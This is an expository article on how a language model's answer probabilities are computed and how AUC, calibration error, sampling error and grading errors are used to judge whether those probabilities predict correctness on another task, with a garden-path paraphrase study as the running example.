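# How well a language model's answer probabilities predict its correctness on other tasks

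## How a language model's answer gets a probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the text so far is a question with a fixed set of answers, some of that probability goes to those answers, so researchers can record how much each one received as well as which one the model gave. They use these probabilities to rank a model's answers from least to most certain, to track its progress during training, and to compare it with human readers. Less often, they use them to predict how well the model will do on the same material in another task.

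In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave language models the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man hunted the deer. They counted "no" as the right answer, because the sentence does not state what the man was hunting. They also asked models to paraphrase the sentence by splitting it in two. The correct paraphrase is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.7, does that probability help predict whether it will split the sentence correctly?

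The sentence, its question and its correct answer form one item. The paraphrase is the target task, meaning the task whose outcome we want to predict. The 0.7 is the probability that "no" comes next in the text, not the probability of a good paraphrase. If the two are correlated, it must be because the tasks share something, such as a tendency to treat "the deer" as the object of "hunted". To test for a correlation, researchers check across many items whether the sentences with high answer probabilities are also the ones that the model splits correctly. The result depends in part on which probability they use, since there are several ways to compute it.

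### From logits to an answer

Language models handle text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the list of all tokens that a model can produce is its vocabulary. For a given stretch of text the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write it as follows for a token y after a text x:

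P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x))

Here L(y; x) is the logit of y, and the sum runs over all tokens z in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values for all tokens. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and their ratios depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

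Teaching slides from Stanford University show how next-token probabilities can answer a question. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive sentence, one gives the model a text that breaks off just before the verdict and compares "positive" with "negative" as the next word. Yes-or-no questions work in the same way. In a multiple-choice question the candidates are usually the letters in front of the options. Suppose that a model gives the four letters the logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and that one ignores all other tokens:

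| Option | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 12.76 | 1.00 |

The model's answer is A, the option with the highest probability. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) applies this calculation to the logits of the letters A to D at the end of the prompt.

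### The correct answer and the chosen answer

Suppose the answer key marks B as right. The correct-answer probability, which the model gives to the answer in the key, is 0.21. The chosen-answer probability, which the model gives to the answer it picks, is 0.58. Plaut and colleagues call the chosen-answer probability the maximum softmax probability. Others, including Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, call a version of it the model's confidence.

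The chosen-answer probability and the correct-answer probability are easy to confuse because they are equal whenever the model answers correctly, but they differ when it answers wrongly. On a question with two options, if the correct-answer probability is p, the chosen-answer probability is the larger of p and 1 − p. If the correct answer gets 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another, the chosen-answer probability is 0.9 on both, although the model is right on the first and badly wrong on the second. The correct-answer probability distinguishes the two questions, but computing it requires the answer key.

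The correct-answer probability can be computed only when the correct answer is known, and a person who asks a model a question normally does not know it. Evaluators can use this probability to study a model on questions with known answers. The chosen-answer probability can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so software can read it as the model answers and warn the user when it is low, provided that the company behind the model discloses it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used the written answers of closed models because their probabilities were not accessible. But *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) obtained token probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's programming interface, and Plaut and colleagues obtained them for two OpenAI models.

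Testing the correct-answer probability on its own item proves very little, because correctness is calculated from the same probabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how an evaluator scores accuracy. The evaluator takes the probability of each option, rescales these to add up to 1, picks the largest, and gives a point if it belongs to the correct option. With two options, the model is right exactly when the correct-answer probability exceeds 0.5 (leaving exact ties aside). Every success therefore has a higher score than every failure, so the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, is 1 for any model, even one that guesses at random.

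With four options, the link between the correct option's probability and whether the model answers correctly is a little looser, but most of it still holds by construction. A probability above 0.5 on the correct option guarantees a right answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer, since some other option must have more. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. With 0.40 on the correct option, the model is right if the others have 0.20 each and wrong if one of them has 0.45.

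A real test therefore needs a second task, where the model must produce something new and can fail independently of the first task. However, researchers can usefully test the chosen-answer probability on the same question that produced it, because a model can put 0.95 on a wrong option.

The correct-answer probability still depends on the answer key when it is used to predict results on a second task, because it reflects whether the model got the first question right. That alone may explain any link between the probability and success on the second task. If it does, a record of right and wrong answers would predict success on the paraphrases about as well, and differences in probability between 0.5 and 1 would add nothing. Showing that they add something requires comparing the two predictors or looking only at items that the model answered correctly.

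### Choices that change the number

The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to tokens that are not among the options, such as "The" at the start of a full sentence. The worked example left these tokens out and divided all the probability among the four letters. If the letters together hold only 0.6, the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.58 to 0.35, and the correct answer's from 0.21 to 0.13. Many researchers therefore normalise by dividing each option's probability by the total for all options. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) first applies the softmax to the full vocabulary and then rescales the probabilities of its two answer tokens. This gives the same result as a softmax over the option logits alone, because the full-vocabulary total cancels out.

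Normalising never changes which option has the highest probability within an item, but it can change how items rank against each other. For example, the correct answer to one item might have a probability of 0.30 over the whole vocabulary, while all the item's options together have 0.40. For a second item, these figures might be 0.45 and 0.90. The second item's correct answer has the higher probability over the whole vocabulary, but after normalising, the first item's is higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.50. Normalising can therefore change any statistic that ranks items, including the AUC. Amouyal and colleagues report using the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answer tokens without stating whether they normalised them.

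The effect is often large. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed the calibration error, the average gap between a model's probabilities and its actual rate of correct answers, with and without normalising. Over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, this choice changed the error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, a sentiment test with an altered answer format, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066, although the model and its answers were the same.

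Whether to normalise the probabilities over the answer labels depends on the purpose. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total probability on the labels depended more on whether a model had grasped the task's format than on its doubt about the answer, contrary to the paper's initial hypothesis. Normalising gave more meaningful estimates. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, also found that normalised probabilities separated right from wrong answers better, with gains in AUC of up to 33.1%.

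Schaeffer and colleagues found that normalising weakened the correlation between the probability of the correct answer and the amount of computation spent on training. On a set of school science questions, about 90% of items showed a correlation above 0.75 when the probability was calculated over the whole vocabulary, but only about 40% did after normalising. The normalised probability also depends on how much probability the wrong options get, which fluctuates from model to model. Normalising still helps predict whether an answer is right, because that depends on how the correct option compares with the wrong ones. A paraphrase involves no such options, so neither finding shows which version of the probability to use for predicting it.

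Evaluators must also decide what to score. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish three formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores the probability of each letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator computes how probable the full text of each option is as a continuation. A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores their full text. The multiple-choice format requires the model to match an answer to its label, a skill small models often lack. The cloze format doesn't require this skill, and, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, the order of the options cannot affect it because the model never sees them together. But a full-text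 answer shares probability with other wordings of the same answer, so a model may give "a deer" little probability because "the deer" took most of it.

Full-text answers also vary in length. The probability of such an answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so each further token can only lower it. An answer of two tokens with 0.5 each comes to 0.25, while an answer of four tokens with 0.6 each comes to 0.13, although each token of the longer answer is more probable. Corrections for length use different units. *LUMOS* (2026) takes the geometric mean per token, which gives 0.5 and 0.6 in this example and so ranks the longer answer higher. *Evalita-LLM* (2025) describes a correction, built into widely used evaluation software, that divides the logarithm of the probability by the answer's size in bytes. Qian and colleagues divide by the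 number of characters.

They also test a correction with a different aim, which subtracts the logarithm of the answer's probability without the question. Some phrases are common whatever the question is, so this correction scores an answer only by the proportional increase in probability that the question gives it. An answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 then scores higher than one that rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The result is no longer a probability and can exceed 1.

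The wording of the prompt also affects the probability, and averaging over several prompts reduces this variation. Amouyal and colleagues asked each model every question eight times, combining two sets of general instructions with four orders of the worked examples, and averaged the probabilities. The average does not show how much the probability varied between prompts. An average of 0.7 for the correct answer could come from eight prompts that all gave 0.7, or from five that gave 0.94 and three that gave 0.30. In the second case, the model would have answered a two-option question wrongly on three of the eight prompts.

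Together, such choices can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two setups that differed in format, length correction, measure and method of combining tests. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other. In wider comparisons, they judged setups by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were from chance and how stable the rankings were. For models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correct-answer probability without normalising over the options won 93% of its comparisons, and plain accuracy won 6%. For three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Using several prompts worked better than using one at both sizes. These results concern averages over whole tests, and a score that tracks training well may not be the best predictor for a single item.

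### Self-judged truth and stated confidence

Two other quantities are often called confidence. The first is the probability a model assigns to an answer being true. Researchers measure it by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the next-token probabilities. Xie and colleagues ask for "Yes" or "No" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for both words. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asks the model to choose between "true" and "false" and uses the common name P(True). The method suits questions with free-form answers, where the probability of any one wording means little.

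Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "85%". Because it is ordinary generated text, researchers can collect it without access to the model's probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for such numbers. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time.

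Neither a model's stated confidence nor P(True) can replace the probability of the answer itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on a hard test with ten options per question, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probability for the same questions. Tran followed one model through conversations in which the user kept replying. The model's stated confidence fell, the length-corrected probability of its answers often rose, and P(True) mostly stayed the same.

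### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base language model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, and they often label it "instruct" or "chat". This further training may include more next-token prediction, on examples of good replies. Xie and colleagues describe other parts of it, which reward the model for outputs that score well or push it towards the preferred one of two replies.

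Early base models followed instructions so poorly that their free continuations were hard to interpret, so it made sense to find their answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. Instruction-tuned models reply in sentences, and the first token of a sentence may not be the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this token can mislead. The reply may open with a word that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with an option letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with their written answers and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers.

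The error can be large when the model reasons before it answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason through science questions and scored the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 0.142, against 0.796 with prompts that asked for the answer directly. When they added the words "Final answer:" to the same replies and let the model produce one letter, accuracy was 0.808.

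One remedy, used by Cappelletti and colleagues, is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter is the natural next token. Plaut and colleagues instead let the model write its reply, find the answer letter in it and take the probability at that point. For models that reason first, *LUMOS* computes the probability of the answer given the question and the model's own reasoning. However, if the reasoning has already named an option, a probability close to 1 may show only that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

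## What the AUC measures and how to read one

Computing an AUC requires a score for each item and a record of whether the model succeeded on that item in the target task. In the garden-path study by Amouyal and colleagues, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and a success is a correct paraphrase.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure. It is 1 if the ranking is perfect and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the outcome. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to have higher scores than successes.

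### Counting pairs

Suppose a model paraphrases five sentences and gets three right. The successes have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the failures have scores of 0.65 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.65, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a general formula. For m successes with scores s and n failures with scores f, it amounts to:

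AUC = (1 / mn) × Σ Σ [ I(s > f) + ½ I(s = f) ]

The double sum runs over all pairs of a success and a failure, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. If the lowest success had scored 0.65 instead of 0.6, it would have tied with a failure, and the AUC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92.

The sum is also the test statistic U that Henry Mann and Donald Whitney described in 1947, so the AUC is U divided by the number of pairs. With many items, computing U from ranks is quicker. When all the items in the example are ranked from lowest to highest, the three successes come 2nd, 4th and 5th, and these ranks add up to 11. The smallest total that three items could have is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so U = 11 − 6 = 5.

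The rule for ties matters most when a model states its confidence in words or round numbers. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions across 12 datasets. Token probabilities rarely tie exactly, so papers that use them sometimes leave out the half credit. The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) counts only pairs in which the success scored strictly higher. Taken literally, it would give an AUC of 0 to a model with the same score for every item, when the AUC should be 0.5 because such a score is uninformative.

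### The curve behind the name

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which takes its name from wartime work on radar receivers, and many papers write AUROC for the area. To draw it, imagine software that accepts every item whose score reaches some cut-off. As the cut-off falls, the software accepts more of the successes but also more of the failures:

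| Cut-off | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The ROC curve plots the share of successes accepted (vertical axis) against the share of failures accepted (horizontal axis). It rises by a third with each success and moves right by a half with each failure. Its height is 2/3 at the first failure, because two of the three successes had higher scores, and 1 at the second. The area is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, the same as the share of pairs in order. The area always equals this share, because the height at each failure is the share of successes with higher scores. If the score is unrelated to success, both groups are accepted at the same rate, so the curve follows the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

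### Discrimination and calibration

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks successes above failures. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. A model can have either property without the other.

A model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one has an AUC of 1, because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But its calibration is poor, because the answers at 0.8 are never right. A model that gives 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. But because all its scores are equal, its AUC is 0.5 and its probabilities are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

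The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, define it as the average distance between a confidence value and the chance of a correct answer at that value. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Steyvers and colleagues use bins of equal width and this formula:

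ECE = Σ (size of bin / number of answers) × | average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin |

An ECE depends on the choice of bins as well as on the model. If the first model above is right half the time, its answers at 0.9 are off by 0.1 and its answers at 0.8 are off by 0.8, so its ECE is 0.45 when the two groups fall into different bins. With four equal bins, both groups would fall into the one from 0.75 to 1, with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE would be 0.35.

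Real scores can come close to these extremes. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on reasoning problems, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One score was the probability of the model's entire response, including its reasoning. On MATH, a set of advanced mathematics problems, this score had an average AUC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.50. The ECE was high because the score multiplies hundreds of token probabilities, which gives nearly 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Half the answers were right, so the average gap between score and accuracy was about 0.5. The ranking worked partly because wrong answers tended to come with longer responses, which have lower probabilities. On a set of logic and common-sense problems, where lengths differed less, the AUC was 0.64.

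For the confidence score that Li and colleagues propose, ECE and AUC were almost uncorrelated across models, with a coefficient of −0.147. A model's calibration is therefore a poor guide to how well its scores rank its answers.

When the score comes from one task and the outcome from another, discrimination is more natural to measure. A probability of 0.7 for "no" is not a forecast about the paraphrase, so a model might paraphrase only 30% of such sentences correctly without the 0.7 being wrong. The score could still be useful if the model more often paraphrases sentences with higher probabilities correctly, which is what the AUC measures.

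### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the scores in the example gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.09, but the same five pairs are still in order. A success at 0.9999 and a failure at 0.9998 count as much as a success at 0.9 and a failure at 0.1. This is useful when a model's probabilities bunch near 1, as long as the small differences between them are meaningful.

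However, a change to the scores is only certain to leave the AUC the same if it applies the same increasing function to every item's score. Normalising over the answer options doesn't do this, so it can change the AUC. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, preserves the order of the items if each question has two options. With four options, it may change the order, because the new probability of an answer also depends on how the remaining probability was spread over the other three.

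The AUC also doesn't depend on the share of successes. If a researcher duplicated every success in a dataset, the number of pairs would double and the proportion in order would stay the same. Researchers can therefore compare AUCs across datasets with different success rates, although in practice a model's accuracy and its AUC often change together. But the share of successes matters to anyone who acts on the score. Suppose a cut-off flags 64% of failures and 36% of successes as doubtful. If half of all items are failures, 64% of the flagged items are failures. If only a tenth of all items are failures, the AUC is the same, but only about one in six flagged items is a failure.

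The AUC also doesn't give a cut-off, and two scores with the same AUC can even suit opposite purposes. One score might rank half of the successes above everything else and put the remaining items in random order. Another might rank half of the failures below everything else and put the rest in random order. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but the first is good for picking out items that are safe to accept, and the second is good for finding items to reject.

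A high AUC can also come from differences between groups of items. Researchers often build their items in several conditions, for example garden-path sentences and easier versions of them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every item in an easy condition and succeeds on 80% of them, and gives 0.6 to every item in a hard condition of equal size and succeeds on 20%. Within each condition all the probabilities are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the conditions raises it to 0.80, because the probabilities differ between conditions even though they contain no information about individual sentences within a condition. Researchers therefore also need to compute the AUC within each condition to find out whether the probability predicts success on individual items.

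### What counts as a high AUC

An AUC of 0.70 means that 70% of pairs are in order and 30% are not. Another way to picture it is to suppose that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell-shaped (normal) curves with the same spread. The AUC then depends only on the distance d between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the distance for several AUC values. The last column shows the result of placing a cut-off halfway between the two averages.

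| AUC | Distance in standard deviations | Successes above / failures above a halfway cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% / 43% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% / 36% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% / 28% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% / 18% |

At an AUC of 0.70, the two groups still overlap heavily, and the halfway cut-off misclassifies about a third of the items. Probabilities don't follow normal curves, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. But the AUC depends only on how the items are ordered, so this way of reading it still holds if some order-preserving change of scale would give both groups normal curves of equal spread.

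Many papers call an AUC above 0.7 "acceptable" and one above 0.8 "excellent". These labels are a rule of thumb from *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow. The psychologist John Swets had suggested a different scale in 1988, on which values between 0.7 and 0.9 were good enough for some purposes and only those above 0.9 indicated high accuracy. Neither scale is derived mathematically. An AUC of 0.70 might be high enough to decide which answers to check first but far too low to decide which medical answers to leave unchecked.

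An AUC is more informative when compared with that of a simpler predictor, such as whether the model answered the first question correctly. This predictor has only two values, so many pairs are tied. Suppose the model answered correctly on 70% of the sentences it later paraphrased well and on 40% of those it paraphrased badly. The predictor's AUC is then 0.5 + ½ × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.65. If the probability of the correct answer has an AUC of 0.70 on the same sentences, 0.15 of its 0.20 advantage over chance comes from whether the answer was right, and finer differences in probability add only 0.05.

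For comparison within a single task, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's probability for its chosen answer separated right from wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The AUC was 0.751 for GPT-3.5 and 0.746 for PaLM 2, two models from 2022 and 2023. People who read the models' explanations without seeing the probabilities judged which answers were right with average AUCs of 0.589 and 0.602. The researchers picked 350 questions for each model to cover the range of probabilities fairly evenly. A different mix of questions could give a different AUC, so these figures are only a rough guide to what is normal.

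### Sampling error and comparisons between models

An AUC from a limited set of items is an estimate. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error. With A for the AUC, m successes and n failures, it is:

SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / mn }

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two randomly drawn successes both outrank the same failure, and Q₂ the chance that one success outranks two randomly drawn failures. The formula needs these terms because the pairs are not independent. A single failure with an unusually high score puts many pairs out of order at once. For an AUC of 0.70 it gives:

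| Successes | Failures | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.016 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With a hundred items, an AUC of 0.70 is compatible with anything from a weak relation to a fairly strong one. The uncertainty depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the correct or the incorrect answers. If a model rarely fails, there are few failures to compare with its successes, so its AUC is uncertain even if it has solved many items.

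The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Psycholinguists often write several versions of each sentence that share most of their words, and a model that handles one version well is likely to handle the others well. A hundred such items contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly resample the data with replacement and recompute the AUC. They should draw whole sets of related sentences rather than single items.

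When two AUCs come from the same items, their errors may be correlated. Some sentences are easy for most models, so if the test happens to contain many of them, both AUCs may be off in the same direction. Part of the error then cancels in the difference between the AUCs. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this cancellation. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.052. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.074, and a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is only 0.047, and a difference of 0.12 is more than two and a half times that.

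Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published the standard paired test in 1988. It first calculates the share of failures that each success outranks. In the five-sentence example, these shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and their average is the AUC. It also calculates the share of successes that outrank each failure, here 2/3 and 1. The test uses the variation in these shares to calculate the standard error of one AUC. It compares each item's shares under two different scores to calculate the correlation between the errors of the two AUCs.

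In its usual form, DeLong's test requires both scores to predict the same outcomes. It can compare two scores from one model, such as its answer probability and its stated confidence, as predictors of whether that model's paraphrases are correct. Two different models succeed on different sentences, so their outcomes differ. To compare them, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws one sample of sentences for both models and records the difference between their AUCs.

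### Errors in the correctness labels

None of these calculations accounts for items wrongly marked as successes or failures. On a multiple-choice question, software can check the answer against the key. A paraphrase or a free-form answer needs a grader, which may be a person, another language model or a program that counts the words shared with a reference answer. All of these graders make mistakes, and the effect on the AUC depends on whether the mistakes are linked to the score.

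Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the case of independent errors by splitting the pairs into types. If both labels in a pair are correct, the pair is in order with a chance equal to the true AUC. If one label is wrong, the pair really consists of two successes or two failures, and the chance is 0.5. If both are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round, and the chance is 1 minus the true AUC. Let a be the share of items labelled as successes that really are successes, and b the share of items labelled as failures that really are failures. The sum over all types then simplifies to:

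measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Independent errors therefore pull the AUC toward 0.5, to the same degree for every score tested on those labels. On average, the scores keep their ranking if a + b is more than 1. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler version for equal numbers of successes and failures. If each label is wrong with probability p, the measured AUC is the true AUC × (1 − 2p) + p. With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

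Labelling errors lower the AUC more when there are unequal numbers of successes and failures. If 90% of items are successes and a random tenth of all labels are wrong, half of the items labelled as failures are really successes. By the general formula, an AUC of 0.80 then falls to 0.65. A low AUC for a very accurate model may therefore be due as much to grading errors as to the model's probabilities.

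Grading errors linked to the score are more harmful than unrelated ones, since they can raise one score's AUC and lower another's. Length is the best-documented cause. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities, and some grading programs mark them down because the extra words reduce the overlap with a short reference answer. A long but correct answer then gets a low score and is wrongly labeled a failure, which adds false evidence that low scores predict failure.

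Santilli and colleagues tested how much the method of labelling answers as correct matters. They had four models of about 7 billion parameters write one-sentence answers to questions from four datasets, and computed eight kinds of uncertainty score. They then labelled the answers in seven ways, including word overlap, similarity of meaning as measured by a smaller model, and the verdict of a large language model acting as judge. The ranking of the scores changed with the labels. Answer length alone competed well with more sophisticated uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or measured similarity, but it came last when they came from judge models. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the judge models' labels matched theirs best.

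This makes judge models the better choice, but they are imperfect. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both grades the answers and helps to compute the score, its errors are likely to affect both the grades and the score. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AUCs based on a single judge varied with the judge model, its prompt and chance, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging the AUCs from four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. They also inspected questions on which the judges disagreed and often found that the answer key was wrong. For example, one question asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the key gave "(Wild) at" instead of "wild cat".

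Researchers can also make a score look better by choosing a grader that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores on question-answering tests and counted how often each ranked in the top three, once with labels from a range of judge models and once with whichever grading method favoured that score. The probability of the least likely token in the answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests with the range of judges and in 50% with the favourable method. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

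Many graders give marks on a scale, so researchers must choose a pass mark before they can compute an AUC. Huang and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's answers to some 11,000 trivia questions from 0 to 1 by word overlap, then varied the pass mark. The probability of the whole answer looked worse than the other confidence scores when the pass mark was below 0.2, but looked the best when it was above 0.8. They found no principled way to set the pass mark.

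Labels for paraphrases can be distorted in the same way. If a word-counting program marks down paraphrases of long sentences, and the model also gives lower answer probabilities to questions about long sentences, the AUC will be too high. A human check of a sample of the labels, including some from both ends of the score range, would reveal such a link.

### Another measure called AUC

Some papers use "AUC" for the area under a different curve. Shrivastava and colleagues rank a model's answers by confidence, keep only the most confident fraction (the coverage), and compute the accuracy of those answers. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the same idea under the name "area under the accuracy-rejection curve".

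In the five-sentence example, accuracy is 1 for the top item, 1 for the top two, 2/3 for the top three, 3/4 for the top four and 3/5 for all five. The average, 0.80, is close to the ordinary AUC of 0.83, but the two measures have different chance levels. Random scores would keep successes and failures at the same rate, so accuracy would be about 0.6 at every level of coverage, and so would the area. The chance level of this measure is the model's overall accuracy, rather than the 0.5 of the ordinary AUC.

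The highest possible value also depends on accuracy. A perfect ranking puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, and for a large test with accuracy a, its area is a × (1 − ln a), where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lin and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 was right on 87.4% of trivia questions, so random scores got an area of 0.874 and perfect ones 0.992. OPT, an older and weaker model, was right on 8.6% of a harder set, so random scores got 0.086 and perfect ones 0.297. An area of 0.29 would therefore be nearly perfect for OPT, even though random scores got about three times that for GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues note that any score looks good on this measure if the model is accurate enough.

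The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is useful for showing how accurate a system would be if it declined to answer when unsure. But it can't be read like an ordinary AUC, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer got higher confidence than the incorrect one. When Shrivastava and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 405B to state its confidence on 14 tests, the average area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.762. The ordinary AUC for the same answers was 0.575, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

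Which method scores better can also depend on the measure. For GPT-4o, Shrivastava and colleagues compared two ways of getting confidence scores. One combined 15 sampled answers and their stated confidences. The other repeatedly asked the model which of two questions it was more confident about, then ranked the questions from its choices. The comparison method had the higher accuracy-coverage area (0.872 against 0.854), but the sampling method had the higher ordinary AUC (0.774 against 0.762). Sampling can change the answer as well as the confidence, so the two methods may have differed in accuracy, which directly affects the accuracy-coverage area.

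## The garden-path study: from answering a question to paraphrasing the sentence

The study by Amouyal and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a model's answer probability predicts how it will handle the same material in another task. However, the study is mainly about how people and language models understand garden-path sentences, which at first suggest a reading that the rest of the sentence rules out. The paper uses the paraphrasing task to check its main results and reports the AUC in a single paragraph, with few details.

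In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". Then they reach "ran", which needs a subject. Only "the deer" can be that subject, so "hunted" has no object. People often understand that the deer ran but still believe that the man hunted it. The question "Did the man hunt the deer?" tests for this leftover belief.

### The sentences and the answers

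The 228 sentences come from 69 sets. In 45 of these sets, the first verb is optionally transitive, meaning that it can be used with or without an object, as "hunted" can. Each of these 45 sets has four versions, made by applying neither, either or both of two changes. The first change reorders the clauses, giving "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has the same meaning but doesn't lead a reader to take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". The second replaces "deer" with a noun that is less plausible as the object, such as "child". To choose such nouns, the researchers had GPT-4 rate sentences for plausibility from 1 to 7 and kept pairs whose ratings differed by at least 3 points.

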